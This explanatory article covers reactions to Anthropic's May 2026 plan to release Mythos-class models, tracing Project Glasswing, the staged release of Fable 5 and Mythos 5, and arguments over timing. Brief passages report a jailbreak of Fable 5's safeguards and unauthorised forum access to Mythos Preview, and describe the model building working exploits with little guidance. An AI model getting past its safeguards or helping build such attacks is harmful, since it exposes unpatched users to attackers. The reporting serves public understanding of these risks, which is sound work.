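# Reactions to Anthropic's May 2026 plan to release Mythos-class models to all customers

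## What Anthropic announced on 28 May 2026, and what came before it

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of large language models. On 28 May 2026 it said it expected to bring "Mythos-class models" to all its customers "in the coming weeks". The name comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. That model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks, so Anthropic had given it only to organisations it selected, for defensive work.

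Security experts, executives, political leaders and investors disagreed about whether defenders had had enough time to fix their software before attackers could get a comparable model. They also disagreed about whether safeguards on a public model could replace restricted access.

### The security terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is the working code or method that uses the flaw in an attack, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A patch protects users only once they install it, and many are slow to do so.

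*Project Glasswing* (2026), the progress report that Anthropic published on 22 May, gives the example of wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library (a ready-made component that programmers build into their own products) used by billions of devices. Such libraries check certificates, the digital documents that prove a website belongs to, for example, a particular bank. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. A patch is now available, but devices that haven't installed it are still vulnerable.

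Until wolfSSL's developers learned of it, this flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker or that attackers are using before a fix exists. An N-day is a known vulnerability that many users have not yet patched. N-days pose their own risk because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the day of the launch, reported that the model could write exploits for both.

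People who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell the maker privately first and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. By convention, they publish 90 days after the discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic follows this convention. The delay protects users, but it meant that in April and May Anthropic could describe only a small part of what the model had found. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of reports they were holding back. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it lets anyone confirm later that the document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since.

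### From the March leak to Project Glasswing

The public first heard of the model through an accidental leak, which Fortune reported on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). According to the article, Anthropic had left a draft blog post about "Claude Mythos" and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its blog publishing system. The system made every uploaded file public by default.

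At the time, Anthropic sold its models in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with Opus the largest. The draft described a new tier above Opus, more capable and more expensive, and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic planned to release the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own code, "giving them a head start" on the attacks it expected once other models caught up. The phrase is still used, and most of the later argument about timing is about the length of the head start, meaning the time defenders had to find and fix flaws with Mythos Preview before comparable models were widely available.

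On 7 April Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed eleven outside partners. They were the technology companies Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that participants could scan their own code and the open-source code they rely on.

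Fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who depends on it, so giving the model first to a few dozen well-placed organisations could reduce the risk for a very large number of people. Everyone else had to wait because the model could help attackers find flaws just as well as it helped defenders. Using it did not require expertise, either. Carlini and colleagues described how Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and woke up to a complete, working exploit.

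Anthropic also could not simply remove the model's ability to write exploits. It had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. They expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might come out ahead in the short run if AI companies released such models carelessly. They presented the limited release as a way to improve the security of the most important systems first.

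On 7 April, Anthropic made two statements about wider release that later commentary often conflated. It said that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and that its "eventual goal" was to enable its users to deploy Mythos-class models safely and at scale. "Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for models about as capable as Mythos Preview, the tier above Opus. Anthropic therefore ruled out a public release of one model, at least for the time being, but never presented the restriction on that level of capability as permanent.

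The condition for lifting the restriction was progress on safeguards, meaning measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that detects such requests and blocks the answer. Anthropic said it would try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and it did so the following week with Claude Opus 4.7. In the release post, Anthropic said it had also experimented with limiting that model's hacking ability specifically during training, and that what it learned from the safeguards in real use would help it work towards "a broad release of Mythos-class models". Anyone who read the April posts closely would have known that a general release was coming, but not when.

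### The statements of 22 May and 28 May

By 22 May, Anthropic had about six weeks of results from its partners, who had found serious flaws faster than anyone could check and patch them. Most of the progress report is about that bottleneck. Near the end, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet released Mythos-class models to the public because no company, itself included, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It looked forward to a general release "in the near future", once it had built the safeguards, but gave no date.

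Six days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, and in the post announcing it Anthropic returned to the subject in a single paragraph. Set side by side, the two statements look like this:

| | 22 May, Glasswing progress report | 28 May, Opus 4.8 post |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic would release | Mythos-class models | Mythos-class models |
| To whom | "a general release" | "all our customers" |
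| On what condition | "far stronger safeguards" | "stronger cyber safeguards" |
| State of the safeguards | No company has strong enough ones | "swift progress" |
| When | "in the near future" | "in the coming weeks" |

The first three rows barely differ. The 28 May announcement added a timetable and a report of the progress behind it. *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story that ran in Insurance Journal, noted that Anthropic had given no timeline the previous Friday.

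Anthropic's two statements in the fourth row are compatible. It said on a Friday that adequate safeguards did not exist and on the following Thursday that they nearly did, but a company can make swift progress on something it has not finished. The 28 May statement was a forecast about work still in progress. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that it and, to its knowledge, every other AI developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June, it declared the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and released a model.

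### What the 28 May text left open

The passage was easy to miss. It appeared in "What's next?", the last section before the prices, after long accounts of Opus 4.8's honesty and of new features for programmers. Within that section, it came after a remark about cheaper models.

The announcement was also carefully worded. Anthropic wrote that it expected "to be able to" bring the models to customers, which is weaker than a promise and depends on the safeguards being finished. It referred to "Mythos-class models" and did not mention releasing Mythos Preview itself, which was consistent with its position on 7 April.

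The largest gap concerned access. Anthropic said that "all our customers" would get a Mythos-class model, but not whether they would all get the same one, or whether an ordinary customer could use it for the security work that Glasswing partners were doing. It also did not describe the safeguards, explain how it would judge whether they were good enough, or say whether anyone outside the company would check them. People who responded in the following days had to guess, so two people worried about the release could have different products in mind, such as Mythos Preview itself or a version that refused to hack.

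On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for vetted users and had some of those safeguards lifted. All customers therefore got a Mythos-class model, but most did not get its full security abilities. Customers who paid by usage had full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Anthropic planned to include it in subscription plans only until 22 June, then charge subscribers extra for it until the company had more computing capacity.

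### How headlines shortened it

Much of this precision disappeared within hours. Kachwala (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos in coming weeks, launches Opus 4.8* that Anthropic was working to release its "Mythos model" to all customers, but did not mention that the release depended on safeguards. A Malaysian newspaper carried that version, and a US radio station carried a shorter one in which Kachwala wrote "Mythos models" and again omitted the condition.

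Other outlets dropped the distinction between Mythos and Mythos-class models in their headlines but kept it in the text below. The full headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, in Fortune, includes "'Mythos' AI model is coming soon", but the article refers to "Mythos-class models" and explains that Anthropic had made wider release conditional on safeguards. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* ends with "and Mythos is coming in weeks", but the summary below it refers to Mythos-class models.

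Some outlets described the plan accurately. Bloomberg's "Mythos-Level AI Models" is a fair paraphrase, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Debuts Claude Opus 4.8, Teases Upcoming Launch of 'Mythos-Class Models'* uses Anthropic's own term. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* was the most exact of the short reports. It said that a Mythos-class model should reach all customers in the coming weeks, after stronger safeguards are developed.

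Omitting the word "class" makes it seem that Anthropic reversed its April decision and was releasing the same model it had called too dangerous to release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) still blurred the distinction between the model and the class after the release. On 9 June it described Anthropic as having gone from restricting "this model" to publishing a version of it, although Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview.

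On 28 May Anthropic also announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and Nolan covered the funding, Opus 4.8 and the Mythos-class plan in one article. A comment on "Anthropic's announcement" from that day or the next could therefore be about any of the three.

### The events people were reacting to

Only twelve days separate the 28 May statement from the release of Fable 5, so the reactions to the plan as such fall in a narrow window. Much of what people have since quoted in the debate comes from outside it. A remark from April is about a model that Anthropic was withholding, and one from mid-June is about a product that people had already tried, or about the US government's order against it. The restricted period, in which Anthropic offered a Mythos-class model only to selected organisations, ran for nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June. These are the events that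 reactions addressed, up to the return of Fable 5:

- 26 March: Fortune reports the leak of Anthropic's draft post about Claude Mythos.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and launches Project Glasswing.
- 22 May: Anthropic publishes its Glasswing progress report and says no company has strong enough safeguards.
- 28 May: Anthropic says it expects to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks".
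- 2 June: Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users.
- 12 June: The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone, as it explained in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
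- 26 June: The US Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 30 June: The government lifts its export controls on both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- 1 July: Fable 5 is back online worldwide, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

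## The case for wider release

The most developed arguments for giving more people a Mythos-class model date from April, before Anthropic gave a timetable. Replies to the 28 May plan are shorter and come mostly from people in business. Advocates also wanted different kinds of access. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and writer, wanted outside researchers to get access, while Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wanted a public version that refused most security requests.

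### Rivals would soon have similar models

On 2 June Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models "within 6 to 12 months", and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security firm Corridor and a former head of security at Facebook, had given a similar figure at the April launch. He said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

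If these estimates are right, withholding one company's model only postpones the danger. A few organisations can prepare, but everyone else will have no experience of what such a model can do when a competitor first releases one without safeguards. Waiting until the world's software is secure isn't an option either. Anthropic wrote in its April launch announcement that securing it might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months.

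By May, some people thought Mythos already had a rival. On 13 May, Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found the two comparable, and that OpenAI's model was generally available. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that sceptics were still citing the two models' similar benchmark scores on 11 June.

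GPT-5.5 did not fully match Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved both simulated networks, the easier one in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved the easier network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had previously solved the harder one. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Its release is therefore a good precedent for releasing a model with safeguards, but it doesn't show that attackers already had one without them.

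Open-weight models are the better test, and the evidence on them changed over the summer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the best closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The same month, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

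Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the Chinese company Z.ai would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's restricted period was nine weeks. In September, Anthropic said GLM-5.3 had "Mythos-class" hacking ability, according to Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios run by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar assessment.

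An open-weight model nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits less than five months after the April launch. This was less than three months after Anthropic predicted that "many" companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months. Many companies is a harder standard to meet than one, but the people who expected rivals soon were right.

Rivals' progress makes a permanent restriction pointless, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have ended a temporary one in June rather than August. A short gap can equally be a reason to use the remaining weeks well, and Stamos treated it that way in April, when he called Project Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer the earlier date. The Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal on 29 May described the company as in heated competition with OpenAI for business customers.

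### About 50 organisations could not cover everyone's software

Ten days after the April launch, Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Project Glasswing was too narrow. A language model works best on material that resembles its training data, which here means widely used software such as browsers and the Linux kernel. The largest vendors make much of that software, so Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to give them access first.

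Industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks run on more obscure software, and Mythos Preview is probably worse at finding flaws in it when working alone. But an attacker who understands such a system can give the model the knowledge it lacks and use it to find the flaws. The defenders with the same knowledge are specialists in many fields, and Schneier and Lie did not think 50 companies could replace them.

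Schneier and Lie also objected that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding on its own which parts of the world's infrastructure got defended first. If it overlooked a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, people who never had a say would suffer the consequences. They did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and they called its decision to hold the model back evidence of seriousness.

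Their essay offers limited support for a general release. They wrote that what they wanted "doesn't necessarily mean making powerful models like Claude Mythos widely available". They asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

Even that carries a risk the essay does not discuss. A reader called Steve raised it in the comments on Schneier's blog the same day, asking how much worse the danger of abuse would get once professors were sharing the model with their graduate students. Anthropic handled this by widening access gradually. The roughly 150 organisations it added on 2 June came from industries the first group had hardly covered, including power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

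That answers only part of the complaint. Anthropic wrote in the same post that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced security tools, but after eight weeks it had admitted about 200 organisations. It planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards for vetted security professionals, but vetting would have to become far faster to reach most defenders within the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected to have.

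A general release doesn't close this gap if the public model refuses security work. A medical-device specialist who subscribes to Fable 5 gets a model that passes most risky requests to a weaker one, and Anthropic still decides who may use the withheld capabilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a 29 June commentary on the release and the US restrictions, similarly argues that guardrails and restricted access both leave control with a few companies and government agencies. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

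Security professionals argued more forcefully for access after the US government's order of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported on an open letter, led by Stamos, with more than 40 signatories, several of them executives of security companies that have a business interest in good tools. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Saxe complained that attackers were gaining capable open-weight tools just when defenders could not use Mythos.

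Neither was responding to the 28 May plan, but the same reasoning applies to it: if attackers have a substitute, withholding the best model mainly hurts defenders. The letter's evidence weakens this argument somewhat, because its signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Chinese models could all replicate the ability that had alarmed the White House. If so, defenders could get that ability from those models too.

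### Public use would teach more than private testing

In April, Boaz Barak urged Anthropic to release Mythos even if the public version refused too many security requests at first, or passed risky ones to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding tool Codex. What Anthropic did two months later closely resembled his proposal.

Barak argued mainly that a developer learns much more about a model by making it generally available. Barak also thought it risky for a company to keep a powerful model for internal use. One reader who agreed said the worst dangers come from models that only their developer is using, so it is better if the public knows what they can do and independent safety researchers can examine them. Barak's employer, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic and had already chosen this approach for its own product, so the advice was also a defence of OpenAI's practice.

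Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected the idea. Mowshowitz saw the attraction of iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system early and improves it as people use it, but thought defenders first needed enough of a head start to secure the most important software reasonably well. This is a strong argument against giving the public the full hacking ability, but Barak proposed withholding that ability, so the disagreement is about whether the refusals would work. Barak had made the proposal conditional on Anthropic trusting its own safeguards, and as late as 22 May Anthropic did not trust them.

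Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, follows Barak's outline closely. Fortune (2026) reported that its safeguards block responses in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and that in most cases the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also chose to refuse too much rather than too little. ForkLog's *Anthropic Unveils Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company as saying that it had set the protections conservatively to release the model "safely and quickly". Anthropic released it only after trying out safeguards on Opus 4.7 and giving its partners nine weeks with Mythos Preview, which is in effect the order of events that Mowshowitz wanted.

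Within three days of the release, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. As Barak would have expected, outsiders had quickly found something worth knowing, but it was a weakness in the safeguards that Barak's plan depends on. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* treats the episode as an example of the general problem with public releases and concludes that Anthropic's cautious roll-out was justified.

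Among those who responded to the 28 May plan, Jonathan Beresford, founder of the education company MathsTutor, came closest to Barak's view. In comments to TechRound, a British business news site, Beresford expected wider release to bring faster independent testing and more research by teams that cannot afford to train such models. Beresford added that misuse would no longer be theoretical once access was broad, and called for strong abuse detection and documented limits.

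### Neglected software would get fixed sooner

TechRound also published the clearest explanations of the security benefits from people responding to the May plan. It took the news from Reuters and described a release of Claude Mythos itself, so its contributors may have had the full model in mind.

Olli Krebs, a senior vice-president at the identity-verification company Incode, said AI could find vulnerabilities at a scale humans cannot match, which would let defenders find and fix problems much faster. Krebs expected attackers to speed up as well. Krebs also stressed the growing importance of verifying who is real and who is authorised, which is Incode's business.

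Much of the internet runs on open-source software that one or two developers maintain in their spare time, and some of its flaws have gone unpatched for decades. Dominik Hörndlein, a consultant who advises companies on adopting AI, expected a widely available Mythos to quickly expose many of them. But Hörndlein also thought Anthropic had restricted access partly to build anticipation.

Wide access might favour defenders for a technical reason. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier observed on 13 April that it is easier for an AI to find a flaw for repair than to find it and also build a working attack. Defenders don't need to build the attack. But Schneier expected this advantage to shrink as more powerful models became public, and Mythos Preview stood out because it was so good at building working attacks.

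The harder problem is fixing flaws once they are found. Hörndlein conceded that without automated patching and other supporting tools "even the best model produces findings that sit in a backlog". By 22 May some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Giving the model to many more people would send more reports to the same few volunteers.

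Companies that fix their own code are in a better position. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said this was faster than open-source patching largely because these customers did not have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. Wide access would therefore help firms with their own engineers more than the neglected projects Hörndlein had in mind. Opus 4.7 was also already on general sale, so some of the benefit did not require releasing a stronger model.

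By June many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. This could ease the shortage over time, but maintainers would still have to review the patches and users would still have to install them.

### Many customers wanted it for programming

Some of TechRound's contributors cared more about software development than security. David Moosmann, founder of the learning app LearnClash, said he needed about five retries per feature with Opus 4, while Opus 4.7 mostly succeeded the first time. He thought the effect of an even better model on solo developers mattered more for the industry than the security headlines.

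Ben Rometsch, chief technology officer of Hoxton Mix, had not written a line of code by hand in six months and expected Mythos to be an even bigger jump than Opus 4.5. He also believed that releasing it in April would most likely have "taken down the entire internet".

Both are the kind of customer Anthropic wanted to win, and they would lose little if the model refused to hack. A few more weeks of restriction meant slower work for developers like these, a much smaller harm than the one Rometsch feared from an early release.

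## The case for waiting longer

The main reason for thinking Anthropic should have waited longer is that people responsible for insecure software could have spent a few more weeks repairing it. The delay would only have inconvenienced programmers who wanted a better coding tool.

Few well-known security researchers or corporate security chiefs publicly responded to the 28 May plan before Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Most responses came from executives and the trade press. People defending the original restriction in April had made the case for waiting better, and the best evidence for it is in Anthropic's own progress report of 22 May.

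### Finding flaws became cheap, but fixing them stayed slow

Before a software flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to find it, someone has to check that it is real, the maker has to write a patch, and users have to install it. Finding flaws was the bottleneck until Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that checking, reporting and patching now limit how quickly flaws are fixed.

People have to carry out those steps. For open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity, then checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a detailed report. Otherwise the maintainers would have had to do this work, and they were already sorting through a large number of poor AI-generated bug reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, maintainers had patched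 about 6% of the reported flaws by 22 May.

If attackers get an equally capable model, they can't exploit flaws that users have already patched, but they can find the remaining ones as easily as defenders can. Delaying attackers' access by a week gives defenders another week to patch flaws.

Users also need time to install each patch, and attackers who use a model to write exploits give them less time by turning a published patch into an attack sooner. In May, users had more patches than usual to install. Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the normal number, and that Microsoft expected its number of patches to keep growing.

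June was early by the usual disclosure calendar. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April, the day it launched Project Glasswing, the maker's 90 days to fix it would end on 6 July. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic planned to publish full details 135 days after its first private report, or 20 August for the same flaw. Many makers need far less than the 90-day limit, but the two-week average for fixes presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and most of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

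This reasoning gives no end date for the delay. As long as AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, there will still be a backlog in August and in December. Mowshowitz's condition, that defenders secure the most important software first, is sensible but hard to measure. The case for a delay of a few months, in which defenders could deal with the worst known flaws, is much stronger than the case for an indefinite one.

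### The public model had to be useful to attackers

A delay protects people only if the released model would let attackers do more than they could with the tools they already had. There was good evidence that Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would help skilled people. In *Anthropic’s “Mythos-Class” Release Plans Should Put CX Leaders on Alert*, Willing (2026) described how researchers at the security company Calif used Mythos Preview to build a working attack on the core of Apple's macOS in five days. Apple had spent five years developing the memory protection on those machines.

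On 11 May Google said it had detected a major cybercrime group that had already used AI to find an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, a Reuters analysis from 20 May, mentions that case but also quotes practitioners who doubted that a Mythos-level model would immediately make new kinds of attack possible.

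ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, took a middle position in its *Flash Report* on the 28 May plan. It thought inexperienced criminals would gain little at first, because Mythos Preview probably still needed human guidance to complete an attack. Established ransomware groups have the expertise to guide it, and ZeroFox expected AI to cut the time they need from weeks or months to hours. If so, a release would at first speed up existing attackers more than it created new ones. Faster attacks would be enough to support the argument from slow repair, which is about how quickly attacks come compared with patches.

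The public version was also going to have safeguards. Mohammad Moahid, co-founder of Zero To Agent, told TechRound he believed Anthropic had already made the model less likely to carry out dangerous tasks. If such safeguards work, attackers gain little from a release, so its date hardly matters. ZeroFox doubted they would work for long because it expected criminals to share ways around them and find new ones each time Anthropic closed a gap.

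Anthropic was hardly more confident in public. On 2 June it described making safeguards "both strong and precise enough" as a major challenge, because the same security skills have helpful and destructive uses. Anyone who believed that had good reason that week to oppose a release within the month.

### Replies to the 28 May plan

Gil Geron, chief executive of the cloud-security company Orca Security, told TechRound that attackers adopt new AI tools sooner than defenders because governance, internal controls and risk tolerance don't slow them down. A company that wants a new model to repair its software may have to approve the purchase, decide which code the model can read, and test every fix, while a criminal can start on the first day. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, had defended the original limited release on similar grounds. NYU Tandon's *Anthropic's New AI "Mythos"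 Achieves 70% Success Rate in Cyberattack Tests* summarised his argument that autonomous AI speeds up attacks beyond the pace at which people can patch.

But Geron also said the concerns "aren't really about this one release". He thought more of the risk came from companies connecting AI to their own systems: what the AI can reach, what data it can pull in, and how confidently people act on its output. Postponing one model would change none of that. Geron recommended continuous monitoring of how a company uses AI, which is close to Orca's own business.

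Stephanie Herder, a business-growth and project-management executive at Specific Group, opposed the plan more clearly. Herder told TechRound that a system able to find "unlocked doors" in minutes could expose hospitals and public services before fixes were ready, because "repairs still take people, time and money". But Herder accepted defensive use under strict supervision, roughly what Project Glasswing offered.

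Herder also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust controls they could not yet assess. The Croatian technology magazine Bug made the same complaint the day after the announcement. Its article *Anthropicov Mythos stiže svima* objected that Anthropic had judged the model's readiness only by internal tests, with no independent check. It also accused Anthropic of setting itself a standard and then suddenly claiming to have met it. This accusation was premature, because on 28 May Anthropic had only forecast that its safeguards would be ready. The complaint about independent checks was fairer, because Anthropic had mentioned none.

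Schneier and Lie had written in April that such a technology should not depend "solely" on its creators' internal judgment. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) applied that principle to the 22 May report. Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, suspected something "fishy" in the data, and objected to Anthropic withholding the details.

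Anthropic had given reasons for the low number. Many makers were still within their 90 days, Anthropic was probably missing fixes that makers had published without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. If Anthropic was missing fixes, more had been repaired than it had counted, but overloaded maintainers were a reason to slow down. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered without the underlying data.

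Schneier's post is weaker support for waiting than it first appears, because he also denied in it that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, attackers could search for them with another model, and withholding Mythos achieved little.

### Organisations outside Glasswing were the most exposed

Most organisations depend on a supplier to patch the software they run, and then on their own staff to install the patch. TechInformed, citing guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that many small and medium-sized businesses have no dedicated risk-management staff. Many also pay an outside company, called a managed service provider, to run their computer systems. An attacker who breaks into one provider may be able to reach all its customers.

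Sheraz Ali, who runs a digital agency, told TechRound that small businesses without security teams would be unable to compete once attackers had the model. ZeroFox likewise thought the main threat was to poorly defended networks. It expected networks with several layers of active defence to disrupt attacks more successfully, even if attackers targeted them just as often.

Business software can be slow to repair even at companies with security staff. Willing's article of 26 May, which responded to the 22 May progress report before Anthropic had given a timetable, covers the systems companies use to deal with customers, such as contact centres, customer databases and payment processing. These systems rely on layers of open-source and third-party software that the company only partly controls. Their managers are responsible for keeping them running, so they have a reason to delay patches, which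 can cause downtime or break links to older programs.

Willing feared that a broader release before everyone was ready would widen the gap between Glasswing's partners and smaller businesses, healthcare providers and public bodies. Unlike the partners, these organizations might not have the staff to handle a surge of newly discovered flaws.

Anthropic's expansion of 2 June reached some of these sectors, but many of the new partners were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on, so a hospital was more likely to benefit through a supplier than to get the model itself. Even a new partner that passed Anthropic's security checks immediately would have had Mythos Preview for only a week when Fable 5 came out, compared with nine weeks for the first partners. An extra month or two would have made a large difference to the new partners.

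Volunteer maintainers were getting more reports of security flaws than they could handle. Anthropic had partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help them process the reports. More time would have let that help reach them before attackers could find the same flaws.

The gap was also geographical. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, noted in May that Anthropic was sharing the model only with major US technology companies, and called for a joint European approach to software security. Willing also quoted an International Monetary Fund warning that attackers might target poorer countries with weaker defences.

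Extra time would not have helped everyone. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* describes attackers who used the same flaw twice within eight days because nobody had fixed it after the first attack. It argues that the more immediate danger is flaws that makers disclosed months ago but companies still have not patched. A company that leaves a known flaw open for months probably won't fix it just because Anthropic waits until August.

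### The unauthorised access in April

Reports of unauthorised access gave critics one concrete reason to doubt Anthropic's control over the model. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model*.

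In April, Live Science's *Claude Mythos explained* treated the incident as a reason to ask how tightly anyone can control such systems. After the 28 May announcement, Herder saw it as a sign that AI was advancing faster than public accountability, and ZeroFox said it showed how weak AI security could be, though ZeroFox thought it unlikely that criminals had got in.

The incident justifies some distrust of Anthropic, but it is a poor reason to prolong the restriction. Mowshowitz had explained that Anthropic monitored its partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not block their requests, because the partners needed the model's full abilities for their work. An intruder might therefore get more help with an attack than a member of the public would get from a model with safeguards. Each organisation Anthropic admitted also gave outsiders another possible way in.

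On 13 April, Fortune (2026) reported that David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, had predicted the model would not stay secret for long because so many people had access to it. Ten days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the quick leak had not surprised him.

### Waiting also gives rivals time

Lindner thought China would have its own version "in five or six months" whether or not Anthropic released the model, and that an open-source one would follow within a year or two. This is the main reply to the case for waiting, because a delay gives a rival without safeguards more time to catch up before most organisations have used a Mythos-class model.

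How much those organisations would lose by waiting depends on what the public version lets them do, and Fable 5 did not give them the model's full security abilities. Anthropic could have given them more of those abilities by admitting more defenders to Glasswing and its verification programme while delaying the general release. That would have required much faster vetting, but it would not have put the model within every attacker's reach.

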